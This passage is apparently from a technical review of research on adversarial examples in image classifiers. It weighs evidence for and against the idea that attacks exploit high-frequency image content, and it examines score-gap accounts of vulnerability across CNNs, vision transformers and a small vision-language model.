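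A further experiment reweighted the perturbations used in adversarial training, giving weight $\lambda$ to the low-frequency half and the rest to the high-frequency half. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, robust accuracy rose as $\lambda$ increased, although on ImageNet it dropped steeply at 0.9. On CIFAR-10 it rose at first and then fell sharply, which Maiya and colleagues attribute to neglect of the high frequencies that matter on that dataset. Adversarial training that targets the wrong frequencies for its dataset therefore appears to leave the network vulnerable.

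Image size is an obvious confound. Within an 8 × 8 block, the slowest pattern that isn't constant completes half a cycle, which corresponds to two cycles across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but 14 across a typical 224-pixel ImageNet input. A "low" frequency is therefore much finer detail relative to the object in the ImageNet photograph. To address this, Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and repeated the gradient analysis. They report similar behaviour on the smaller images and with VGG-16, an older convolutional architecture. However, two of their three datasets come from the same source, and CIFAR-10 differs from ImageNet in the number of classes and the variety of scenes as well as in its frequencies, so their results show that the dataset matters but not which property is responsible.

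Maiya and colleagues also found that people could not see low-frequency perturbations on the larger images. This challenges an assumption behind the high-frequency explanation, since Wang and colleagues had argued that such perturbations produce visible changes, which would disqualify them as adversarial examples.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* that which frequencies an attack appears to change most can also depend on how finely one divides the spectrum. They compared FGSM and PGD images with the originals using wavelets, short wave patterns that capture where in an image a frequency occurs. When they split the images into a coarse and a fine half, the fine half differed more, as the high-frequency explanation predicts. When they used eight bands, the finest band differed less than two others, which held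 the finer detail within coarser bands. They measured the differences with cosine similarity, which drops most easily where the clean image has little energy. This should exaggerate the difference in the finest band, which makes its third place more significant.

### Small kernels respond to many frequencies

Maiya and colleagues varied the dataset and mostly kept the architecture fixed. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, also compared architectures on the same dataset. They attribute high-frequency attacks partly to the small filters, or kernels, of convolutional networks.

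Under the Fourier uncertainty principle, the narrower a filter is in space, the broader it must be in frequency, so a kernel that covers only a few pixels cannot single out a narrow range of frequencies. In a row of 32 pixels, a kernel that averages all 32 has all of its energy at zero frequency. A kernel that averages three neighbours has only 3/32 of its energy there, or about 9 per cent, which is the most that any three weights can achieve. The rest is spread over other frequencies, including high ones. A kernel of one pixel responds equally to all frequencies.

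The principle does not determine what a network learns, because a three-pixel kernel can still smooth an image and a large kernel can respond only to fine detail. Caro and colleagues prove that smaller kernels concentrate more of the network's energy at high frequencies, but only for linear convolutional networks. The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental.

Caro and colleagues compared three kinds of network on five datasets of small images: ordinary convolutional networks, which have small kernels with shared weights; networks with shared kernels as large as the image; and networks with small filters that have separate weights at every position. For each network they computed the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies, for both the input gradients (a stand-in for the network's overall weights) and the PGD perturbations. It was higher for small shared kernels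 than for image-sized ones. It also differed markedly between small filters with and without shared weights, so small size alone is not enough to produce the higher frequency. MNIST and FashionMNIST behaved differently, which they explain by the lack of useful high-frequency content in those images.

On greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of energy outside a fixed low-frequency range fell as kernel width increased from 3 to 32 pixels, and the trend was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. The text reports this for both weights and attacks, though the plot's caption names only the weights. In a linear network, depth could amplify the trend because the strengths of successive layers multiply.

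In the most direct test of the bias, Caro and colleagues added a faint random pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, so that a network could reach 100 per cent test accuracy by detecting the pattern alone. They restricted the patterns to low, medium or high frequencies. All of the linear networks below reached 100 per cent with the low-frequency patterns, but their results with the medium- and high-frequency patterns differed greatly.

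| Linear network | Layers | No clue | Medium-frequency clue | High-frequency clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-sized kernels, shared weights | 1 | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Image-sized kernels, shared weights | 3 | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small kernels, shared weights | 1 | 41.8% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small kernels, shared weights | 3 | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, separate weights | 1 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
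| Small filters, separate weights | 3 | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

The high-frequency clue was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one. The three-layer network with small shared kernels detected it almost every time, while the network with image-sized kernels hardly benefited from it. All the networks in a column receive the same information, so the differences must come from how the architectures learn.

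On ImageNet, Caro and colleagues attacked pretrained networks, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to each other without convolution. Attacks on purely convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies, attacks on transformers had the lowest, and attacks on hybrids of the two designs fell in between. Transformers with 32-pixel patches had more low-frequency attacks than those with patches of 16 or 8 pixels. Pretrained networks can also differ in training recipe and size, so this comparison is weaker than the controlled comparisons on small images.

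These results are compatible with those of Maiya and colleagues. An attack on a convolutional ImageNet network can have lower frequencies than one on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design but higher frequencies than one on an ImageNet transformer. A lower-frequency attack can be as effective as a higher-frequency one, so the spectra in Caro and colleagues' paper, which show the perturbations' frequencies, are little evidence of whether networks with larger kernels are harder to fool.

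### Sensitivity follows the training images

Godfrey and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the dataset should matter. A linear convolutional network has in effect a separate weight for each frequency. For a single layer with squared error and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on squared weights, the trained weight at a given frequency is approximately

$$\hat v = \frac{\tau}{\lambda+\tau}\,\hat v_{LS},$$

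where $\tau$ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and $\hat v_{LS}$ is the weight that training would find without a penalty. (The formula assumes that different frequencies are uncorrelated, which is roughly true of natural images.) When the images vary a lot at a frequency, the weight hardly changes. When they vary very little, the penalty shrinks it towards zero.

Penalising large weights works against the mechanism in the earlier toy classifier. The low-frequency feature there had a variance of 100 and a weight of 0.1, and the high-frequency feature had a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 2. If these are the unpenalised weights, a penalty of $\lambda=1$ reduces them to 0.099 and 0.4, and $\lambda=10$ reduces them to 0.091 and 0.049. At $\lambda=10$, the low-frequency feature is therefore easier to attack. Whether low variance makes a frequency easier to attack depends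 on how strongly training penalises large weights.

Godfrey and colleagues show that the equivalent penalty favours using only a few frequencies more strongly as the number of layers grows. They predicted that sensitivity would follow the frequency content of the training images, and would follow it more closely with greater depth and a stronger weight penalty.

To test this, they trained networks on ordinary images and on copies with the low frequencies removed. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and measured how strongly the network's output responded to a tiny change along each Fourier wave. This tests the data's influence better than comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, because the photographs and labels stay the same and only the frequency content changes.

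VGG networks trained on ordinary images were less sensitive to higher frequencies. Those trained on the filtered images were least sensitive near the filter's cutoff and more sensitive again at higher frequencies, where the images still had content. In networks with image-sized kernels, greater depth and a stronger weight penalty each brought sensitivity closer to the statistics of the training data. The effect of depth was unclear for VGG networks trained on ordinary images.

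The theory also failed in some cases. Residual connections, which let a signal skip over layers, could break all three predictions. Training with a contrastive objective, which compares images with each other instead of assigning labels, gave very different sensitivities. Networks trained on the filtered images also remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, although those images had no variation there. This sensitivity was probably not left over from before training, because randomly initialised networks often responded more weakly at those frequencies.

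The results for ordinary CIFAR-10 images are hard to reconcile with those of Maiya and colleagues, who found ordinary networks most vulnerable at high frequencies on the same dataset. Residual connections, which ResNet-18 has, might explain part of the difference, but Maiya and colleagues saw the same trend with VGG-16, which has none. Godfrey and colleagues measured gradients, which describe a network's response to tiny changes, rather than successful attacks, and they warn that these gradients cover only a small part of robustness. The evidence that the training data's frequencies have an effect is convincing, but the direction of that effect on an actual attack is less certain.

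### Filtering and recombining adversarial images

One can find which frequencies of an adversarial image cause errors by filtering the finished image instead of restricting the attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed adversarial images through low-pass filters with progressively higher cutoffs. At each cutoff, they compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on natural images filtered the same way. They used FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for perturbations of small Euclidean length.

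Chen and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet. With only the lowest frequencies present, accuracy was nearly the same on adversarial and natural images. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on adversarial images rose to a peak of around 40 per cent, then fell to zero, while accuracy on natural images kept rising to its normal level. They conclude that most of the attack is in the middle and high frequencies.

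The three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) also ended at zero, but the gap between the two kinds of image opened much earlier. It was already 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies and widened quickly. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with all four attacks. This contrast agrees with Caro and colleagues' spectra for ImageNet networks.

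However, the low-frequency part of the perturbation could be harmful even if the gap at low frequencies is small. Heavy blurring makes any image hard to recognise, so accuracy on both kinds of image may be low because little information remains. The early gap in the transformers is more informative, since the filter removed the same frequencies from both kinds of image.

Recombined images avoid the problem because they contain the full spectrum. Chen and colleagues combined the low frequencies of an adversarial image, up to a cutoff, with the high frequencies of the natural image, and also combined natural low frequencies with adversarial high ones. The adversarial middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage on an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Maiya and colleagues found the same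 reversal on CIFAR-10 with a different method, which makes it one of the better-supported results in this area. The recombination results are for ResNet-18 only, so the evidence for a contrast with transformers still comes from filtering.

On the filtered images, adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-10 networks also behaved differently from standard networks. A gap between their accuracy on natural and adversarial images appeared at low and middle frequencies. As the filter let through more detail, their accuracy on adversarial images settled at their ordinary robust accuracy, without the late collapse seen in standard networks.

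Chen and colleagues also averaged the spectra of 1,000 images and their adversarial versions. Attacks on the ordinary network mostly added high frequencies, while attacks on the adversarially trained network added fewer high frequencies and more low and middle ones. But their plot shows the ratio of adversarial to natural amplitude, which exaggerates high-frequency changes as the relative measure in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* does. The experiment with recombined images is much better evidence, because it measures the effect on the network's predictions.

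The results don't fully support the paper's suggestion that simply filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce a convolutional network's vulnerability. Accuracy peaked at about 40 per cent, far below normal for CIFAR-10, and the attacks were aimed at the network without the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could compute gradients through it and put the perturbation into the frequencies it lets through.

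On Tiny ImageNet, Chen and colleagues again place the attack on convolutional networks at middle and high frequencies, while Maiya and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies mattered most. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the two papers define their bands differently and both include the middle frequencies. Even so, it is a reason not to treat "high-frequency on CIFAR-10, low-frequency on ImageNet" as a rule.

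### A vision-language model with no clear preference

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran a similar attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small Alibaba vision-language model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. They used 400 multiple-choice questions about images from the SEED-Bench benchmark. At each step, their version of PGD projected the perturbation onto low or high frequencies and then limited every pixel change to 8/255.

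| Attack | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any frequency | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The flip rate is the share of answers that changed at all. The three success rates correspond to exactly 325, 316 and 329 of the 400 questions, which suggests that they were calculated over all 400. But the model answered only about 62 per cent of questions correctly on unaltered SEED-Bench images, so the attack could have turned at most about 250 right answers wrong. The success rate therefore probably counts every wrong answer after the attack, including answers that were already wrong. If so, the attack raised the error rate from roughly 38 per cent to about 80 per cent.

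The low- and high-frequency attacks differ by only 13 questions, too few to show that either works better. This may be partly because the budget was large. When every attack changes about 95 per cent of the answers, no band can do much better than another. A smaller budget might show a difference.

The noise experiment is harder to interpret. Wani and colleagues added random noise that was low-frequency, high-frequency or unrestricted, and report that each kind changed roughly half of the model's answers. They read this as evidence against the view that such models rely mainly on low frequencies. But in a separate check on 100 images from another dataset, Gaussian noise changed only 2.9 per cent of the same model's answers. Although the datasets and corruption settings differ, a gap this large suggests that some of the changes are due to the test setup. The PGD success rates are more convincing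 evidence that attacks can succeed at both low and high frequencies, but they come from one small model.

The high-frequency explanation therefore holds only in some settings. On CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained convolutional networks with small kernels are vulnerable at high frequencies, and both the images and the kernels probably contribute. This weakness cannot be the general cause of adversarial vulnerability, because attacks also succeed at low frequencies, including against transformers and a vision-language model.

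## Does relying on low frequencies make a network robust?

Researchers have tested whether reducing a network's dependence on high frequencies raises its robust accuracy, by changing the kernels, the training loss or the input. The altered networks usually resist some attacks better than ordinary ones. But on CIFAR-10, none with a published robust accuracy comes close to adversarially trained networks, which classify roughly half of the images correctly under PGD at 8/255.

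How robust a network appears depends heavily on the type of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and computes gradients through the whole network, including any built-in defence. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network and hopes it also fools the target. Transferred attacks, filters and single wave patterns are usually weaker than white-box attacks.

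### Changing the convolution kernels

Wang and colleagues smoothed the kernels of a trained network by adding to each weight a fraction of its neighbouring weights. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (−1, 2, −1) cancels a uniform pattern and multiplies an alternating one by four. Adding half of each neighbour turns it into (0, 1, 0), which leaves both patterns unchanged. They tested this method against FGSM and PGD and claim only that it helps against simple attacks.

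Krishnamachari and colleagues point out that later layers can in principle undo such smoothing. If the next layer in the example had the kernel (−1, 2, −1), the two layers together would amplify the alternating pattern just as before. Later layers cannot adapt if the kernels are smoothed after training, but a network trained with smoothed kernels could learn to compensate.

*Absum* (Kanai, Ida and colleagues, 2019) compared two other ways of constraining kernels. The first, also called Absum, penalises the absolute value of the sum of each kernel's weights. The second, a spectral-norm constraint, limits how much a layer can amplify any input pattern. Tsuzuku and Sato had shown that the pattern a convolutional layer amplifies most is a wave.

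Absum is a poor test of the high-frequency explanation because it penalises the size of the sum of a kernel's weights, which is the kernel's response to a uniform pattern. It therefore penalises an averaging kernel but not the kernel (−1, 2, −1), whose weights sum to zero, however strongly that kernel amplifies fine detail. Kanai and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against Absum networks had no strong bias towards any frequency, while those against networks with the spectral-norm constraint were mostly low-frequency, so the spectral-norm constraint is the more relevant intervention.

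The table gives their accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The low-pass filter keeps the frequencies within a radius of half the image width.

| Test | No constraint | Absum | Spectral-norm constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.5% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
| Most damaging single wave, 10/255 | 11.7% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| Low-pass filtering | 47.5% | 64.5% | 82.1% |
| Transferred PGD, 4/255 | 15.9% | 26.3% | 48.9% |
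| White-box PGD, 4/255 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 13.4% |
| White-box PGD, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The spectral-norm constraint greatly improves accuracy on the first three kinds of altered image, but white-box PGD at 8/255 still succeeds on almost every image. (The white-box rows use a much weaker Absum penalty than the others, so Absum's row-to-row differences are not all due to the attack.) The gain at 4/255, to 13.4 per cent, isn't clearly due to the change in frequencies, because the constraint also limits how strongly each layer responds to any input, which should help against small perturbations of any frequency. Ordinary weight decay, when strong enough, reached 8.4 per cent at 4/255 and 1.9 per cent at 8/255, where it did better than the spectral-norm constraint.

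Kanai and colleagues also combined the constraints with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.8 per cent with adversarial training alone, 49.4 per cent with Absum added and 48.7 per cent with the spectral-norm constraint added. They ran each setting once, so these small differences may be due to chance. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Absum raised robust accuracy from 84.9 to 90.8 per cent, a gain less likely to be due to chance. They conclude that sensitivity to single waves is one cause of vulnerability but not the only one.

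### Penalising high-frequency reliance during training

Instead of constraining the kernels, one can train the whole network to give similar outputs with and without high frequencies. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, used the loss

$$L = L_{CE}(x,y) + \lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x^{low})\|^2 + \lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x^{high})\|^2,$$

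where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f$ gives the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and $x^{low}$ and $x^{high}$ are filtered copies of the image. With only the first penalty, the network has to score an image as it scores the low-pass copy. With both, it also has to match its scores on the high-pass copy.

They attacked the networks with white-box PGD at a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, and checked for misleading gradients. Besides CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, and a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide. The table gives the best robust accuracy over the filter cutoffs they tried.

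| Dataset | Matching one filtered copy | Matching both copies |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| ImageNet subset | 0% | 36% |

The 41 per cent on SVHN came from matching the low-pass copy and depended heavily on the cutoff. Keeping the central 12 × 12 square of Fourier coefficients gave the best result, while a 20 × 20 square gave no robustness.

These results are nearly the opposite of what the high-frequency explanation predicts. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks depend more on high frequencies than SVHN networks do, so removing that dependence should help them more. Yet the low-frequency penalty helped only on SVHN, where Bernhard and colleagues found that ordinary networks already focused on low frequencies and tolerated high-frequency noise. On the ImageNet subset, the network became robust only when it also had to match its scores on the high-pass copy.

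The penalty may not remove high-frequency sensitivity. It compares a natural image with its filtered copy, which differ only by the small amount of fine detail that natural images contain. A network could satisfy the penalty and still react strongly to a larger, artificial change at the same frequencies. As in the earlier toy classifier, a feature can be easy to attack even if it hardly affects the score of a natural image.

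Bernhard and colleagues partly answer this objection with other experiments. CIFAR-10 networks trained entirely on low-pass images became less sensitive to high-frequency noise, and stricter filtering reduced their sensitivity further. But when the researchers attacked one of these networks, the perturbation was concentrated at low frequencies. They also combined the low-frequency penalty with low-pass training images, so that the network never learned from high frequencies. The best robust accuracy was 11 per cent. Removing high-frequency information evidently helps a little on CIFAR-10, but most of the vulnerability remains.

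They report robust accuracy against only one white-box attack, PGD. Their penalty acts directly on the scores PGD uses to compute its gradients, so the 41 and 36 per cent figures would be more convincing alongside results for a gradient-free attack.

Krishnamachari and colleagues controlled frequency sensitivity more directly. They took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image and measured the share of power in each frequency band. Their low-frequency regulariser adds the share above a cutoff frequency to the training loss. The regulariser applies to the network's response to any tiny change, unlike a penalty on natural images and their filtered copies.

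On CIFAR-10, the regulariser reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 94.9 to 87.1 per cent but made it much better at recognising blurred images. On images containing only the frequencies within a radius of 5, its accuracy was 78.3 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent for the ordinary network and 67.5 per cent for an adversarially trained one. When single wave patterns of Euclidean length 4 were added to the images, accuracy averaged over all frequencies was 31.5 per cent for the ordinary network, 47.5 per cent for the low-frequency network and 54.3 per cent for a network regularised to use middle frequencies.

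None of these numbers measures robust accuracy. Krishnamachari and colleagues used PGD to study the spectra of perturbations, and found that the perturbations moved to whichever frequencies the regularised network was most sensitive to. They did not report how often the attacks fooled the network. Moving the perturbations to low frequencies would improve robustness only if the attacker then needed larger perturbations.

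The regulariser does not guarantee robustness, because it penalises the high-frequency share of the gradient's power and not the total. If a network's gradient has a power of 1 at low frequencies and 9 at high ones, the high-frequency share is 90 per cent. Training could reduce this share to 10 per cent by raising the low-frequency power to 81. The network would be just as sensitive to high frequencies as before and far more sensitive to low ones. This case is extreme, but it shows why frequency preference and robustness need to be measured separately.

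### Blurred inputs and brain-like training

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim for low-frequency preference in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They started from two networks trained to resemble the visual system. One was a ResNet-18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with an extra loss that encouraged it to treat two images as similar when they evoked similar responses in a mouse's primary visual cortex. The other was a VGG-19 trained on greyscale TinyImageNet images while also learning to predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex.

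For each test image, they used a gradient-based boundary attack and PGD to search for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label, and kept the best result. They then computed the half-power frequency of the perturbations.

| Network | Mean smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-18, mouse data | 3.09/255 | 0.316 |
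| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG-19, monkey data | 2.64/255 | 0.306 |

The mouse data more than doubled the perturbation an attacker needed, and the perturbations moved to clearly lower frequencies. With the monkey data, the attacker needed a perturbation 37 per cent larger, but its frequencies hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey neurons encode robust features that are not low-frequency. Consistent with this, they estimate that the mouse neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and the monkey neurons about 16.3.

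The gain from the mouse data is still small by the standards of adversarial training. A budget of 8/255 is about three standard deviations above the mean perturbation that the mouse-trained network withstood, so an attack with that budget would probably succeed on nearly every image. An attacker who accepted any wrong label, instead of a chosen one, would need an even smaller perturbation.

Li and colleagues also built hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class. As the cutoff frequency between the two rises, a network eventually switches from the label of the high-frequency image to that of the low-frequency one. The mouse-trained network switched at 0.371 and the ordinary one at 0.528, so the mouse-trained network needed less of the low-frequency image to recognise it. The difference was smaller for the monkey-trained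 network (0.376 compared with 0.426).

They then analysed 17 networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. Six were ordinary, seven were trained for adversarial robustness, two were trained for robustness to natural corruptions such as noise and fog, and two filtered their input. Every robust network had a lower half-power frequency than the ordinary ones, and networks with lower half-power frequencies tended to have larger minimum perturbations. The same correlation appeared on ImageNet. This is good evidence that robust networks tend to rely on low frequencies, but this reliance could again be a side effect of the training.

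The two networks that filtered their input come closer to a causal test. One was a ResNet-18 whose input passed through a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The other kept only the 512 directions, out of 3,072, in which the training images varied most. Both had clean accuracies of about 90 per cent. The attacks could compute gradients through the filters.

The blur multiplies the amplitude of a wave with $n$ cycles across a 32-pixel image by about $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2(n/32)^2)$. With $\sigma=1.5$, a two-cycle wave keeps 84 per cent of its amplitude, a four-cycle wave 50 per cent and an eight-cycle wave 6 per cent. The blur almost eliminates a wave that alternates at every pixel, but it barely hinders an attacker who brightens or darkens large areas. The layers after the blur can also amplify what is left, and would need to multiply the eight-cycle wave by only 16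 to restore it.

Li and colleagues conclude that blurring makes a network about as robust as other methods do. For natural corruptions, they support this with a series of blurred networks and find that both too little and too much blur reduce accuracy. For adversarial attacks, they show the blurred CIFAR-10 network only as a point on a scatter plot and don't report its robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The 11 per cent that Bernhard and colleagues obtained with low-pass CIFAR-10 images suggests that blurring would be much less effective than adversarial training at 8/255, although the two experiments used different networks and filters.

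### What adversarial training does to high frequencies

The experiments described so far changed a network's frequency preference and tested whether it became more robust. Adversarial training is known to make networks robust, so it allows the reverse test of whether their reliance on high frequencies falls as a result. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although ordinary networks were too on SVHN. The ImageNet result fits poorly with Maiya and colleagues' finding that networks were vulnerable at the same frequencies before and after adversarial training.

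In *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Ren and Yan (2022) measured how much a network relies on each frequency using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the frequencies in an image, and the result is the network's score for the correct class. A frequency's Shapley value is how much adding it to the frequencies already present raises the score, averaged over all the orders in which the frequencies could be added.

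Suppose the score is 0 with neither half of the spectrum, 4 with the low half alone, 1 with the high half alone and 6 with both. The high half contributes 1 when added first and 2 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Occluding the high half in the complete image would give 2, because that measures only the second case. The Shapley value is fairer when frequencies interact, but it takes far more computation, so Chen, Ren and Yan estimated it by adding frequencies in random orders.

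One study compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. On clean images, low frequencies clearly raised the score for the correct class in both networks, while the average effect of high frequencies was close to zero. On attacked images, high frequencies strongly lowered that score in the ordinary network, but their effect stayed near zero in the adversarially trained one.

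Adversarial training seems to remove a high-frequency weakness on CIFAR-10. Chen, Ren and Yan also suggest that it reduces clean accuracy because the network stops using helpful high-frequency information. Their evidence for this is less clear, because they first describe the ordinary network's use of high frequencies on clean images as almost absent and later describe it as remarkably positive. An average near zero could also come from large positive and negative values that cancel out, and they show that the pattern varies a lot from image to image.

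They therefore compared absolute values across the ten classes. The more strongly high frequencies affected the ordinary network's scores for a class, in either direction, the lower the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was on that class (correlation −0.88). However, the less robust classes are mostly animals and the more robust ones are mostly vehicles. Animals may be harder to tell apart once an attacker can alter the image, whatever frequencies the network uses.

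A network can also have the frequency profile of a robust network without being as robust. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) froze a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They trained a single linear layer to classify CIFAR-10 images from the model's internal activations, then attacked the resulting classifier with PGD. The adversarial perturbations had less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary classifier and looked similar to those against an adversarially trained one.

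This classifier was more robust than the ordinary one against small perturbations, but it still needed robust training to be competitive. Diffusion models normally add random noise to the image, which can make gradient attacks fail even if the classifier is not robust, so Huang and colleagues fixed the noise. However, the classifier differs from an adversarially trained network in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency preference.

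Adversarial training has meanwhile improved a lot. A standard recipe that Huang and colleagues use as a baseline reaches 55.3 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their best network reaches 72.0 per cent, using 50 million synthetic training images and an extra loss that aligns its activations with those of a diffusion model. The best CIFAR-10 result from a frequency intervention alone was 12 per cent, which Bernhard and colleagues obtained under PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

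If adversarial training worked mainly by suppressing high frequencies, forcing the network to use them again should make it less robust. Bernhard and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 by adding their penalties to adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gave 84 per cent clean accuracy and 55 per cent robust accuracy under PGD. Making the network's scores on each image match its scores on a high-pass copy raised robust accuracy to as much as 60 per cent, with no loss of clean accuracy. Using a low-pass copy instead also raised robust accuracy to 60 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 79 per cent.

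The size of the high-pass gain is uncertain because one of the four cutoffs gave no improvement over plain adversarial training, but none of the four reduced robust accuracy. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network can apparently be required to take account of high-frequency content and still be about as robust as one trained without that requirement.

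## Two non-Bayesian accounts: small score gaps and an uncertainty relation

Making networks rely on low frequencies left most of their vulnerability in place, so something else must contribute to it. Uncertainty is the other main candidate. The word sometimes refers to a distribution over networks, but two accounts need only one trained network. The first uses the gap between the network's two highest class scores. The second uses the uncertainty relation of quantum physics, where "uncertainty" means the statistical spread of a quantity.

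### Near-ties between the top two scores

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) trace adversarial examples mainly to a network's uncertainty about its predictions. They measure this uncertainty by the gap $\Delta_{12}$ between the two highest class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, with a smaller gap meaning more uncertainty.

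Let $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ be the changes that an attack makes to the two scores per unit of budget. While the scores change linearly, the attack flips the label once the budget exceeds

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{\Delta_{12}}{\Gamma_2-\Gamma_1}.$$

Cubuk and colleagues then replace the denominator with its average over the dataset, so images differ only in their gaps. Under this approximation, the adversarial error (the accuracy lost at budget $\epsilon$) equals the share of images whose gap is smaller than $\epsilon$ times that average.

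To estimate this share, they treat the class scores as independent draws from one distribution. The density of $\Delta_{12}$ then approaches a positive constant as the gap approaches zero, so the error at first grows in proportion to the budget. To compare this with measured errors, they fit a power law, $A\epsilon^B$, to the measurements. The theory predicts $B=1$.

As an invented example, suppose that 8 out of 1,000 images fall in each 0.1-wide interval of the score gap, and that an attack reduces the gap by 10 for each unit of budget.

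| Budget | Gap closed | Images flipped | Images flipped if gaps close half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 160 | 80 |

The measured exponents are close to 1 for a wide range of models. Under FGSM, they were between 0.9 and 1.1 for all the ImageNet networks tested, including adversarially trained ones, and between 0.9 and 1.2 for linear, fully connected and convolutional MNIST classifiers. A 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 had an exponent of 0.99. A network that memorised randomly shuffled MNIST labels had an exponent of 1.2 on its training images. PGD gave 1.3 on MNIST. An attack targeting the least likely class gave exponents between 1.8 and 2.5, so the exponent depends on the attack as well as the network.

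The perturbations in this experiment are tiny. Cubuk and colleagues measure $\epsilon$ in brightness levels from 0 to 255, and the ImageNet law holds below 0.2, a fortieth of the usual 8 levels (8/255). Rounding the pixels to whole levels would erase such a perturbation, but the networks still lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy at 0.2. At larger $\epsilon$ the error levels off, and Cubuk and colleagues suspect a different mechanism there. The power law therefore describes images that the network had almost misclassified already, and is much less informative about the confident errors that made adversarial examples famous.

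### Does the gap explain the vulnerability?

One would expect an exponent of 1 from almost any classifier. If the density of images at a decision boundary is finite and nonzero, doubling a small budget doubles the number of images that cross it. Robust and fragile networks can both meet this condition, but they differ in the constant $A$, which depends on the gradients as well as the gaps. In the example above, halving the rate at which the attack closes gaps halves the number of flipped images without changing any of the gaps.

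The scale of the gap is also arbitrary. If all of a network's class scores are multiplied by ten, every gap becomes ten times larger and the network looks far more confident. But the gradients grow by the same factor and every input keeps its label, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before.

Cubuk and colleagues tried to widen the gaps by penalising the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more confident. The gaps grew and the networks resisted white-box attacks better, but their resistance to black-box attacks did not improve significantly. This suggests that the penalty partly made the gradients less useful to the attacker, since the gradient of the usual classification loss is close to zero when a network's prediction is very confident.

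*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence that the gap alone is not the cause. It uses a similar ratio, the score gap divided by the summed absolute difference between the two scores' gradients. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the ratio predicted that 55.0 per cent of images would survive, and 55.6 to 56.2 per cent did. It did much worse on an adversarially trained MNIST network, predicting 57 per cent when 95 per cent survived. Adversarial training made the score gaps smaller, which by itself should make a network easier to fool, but the network became more robust because the gradient difference shrank even more.

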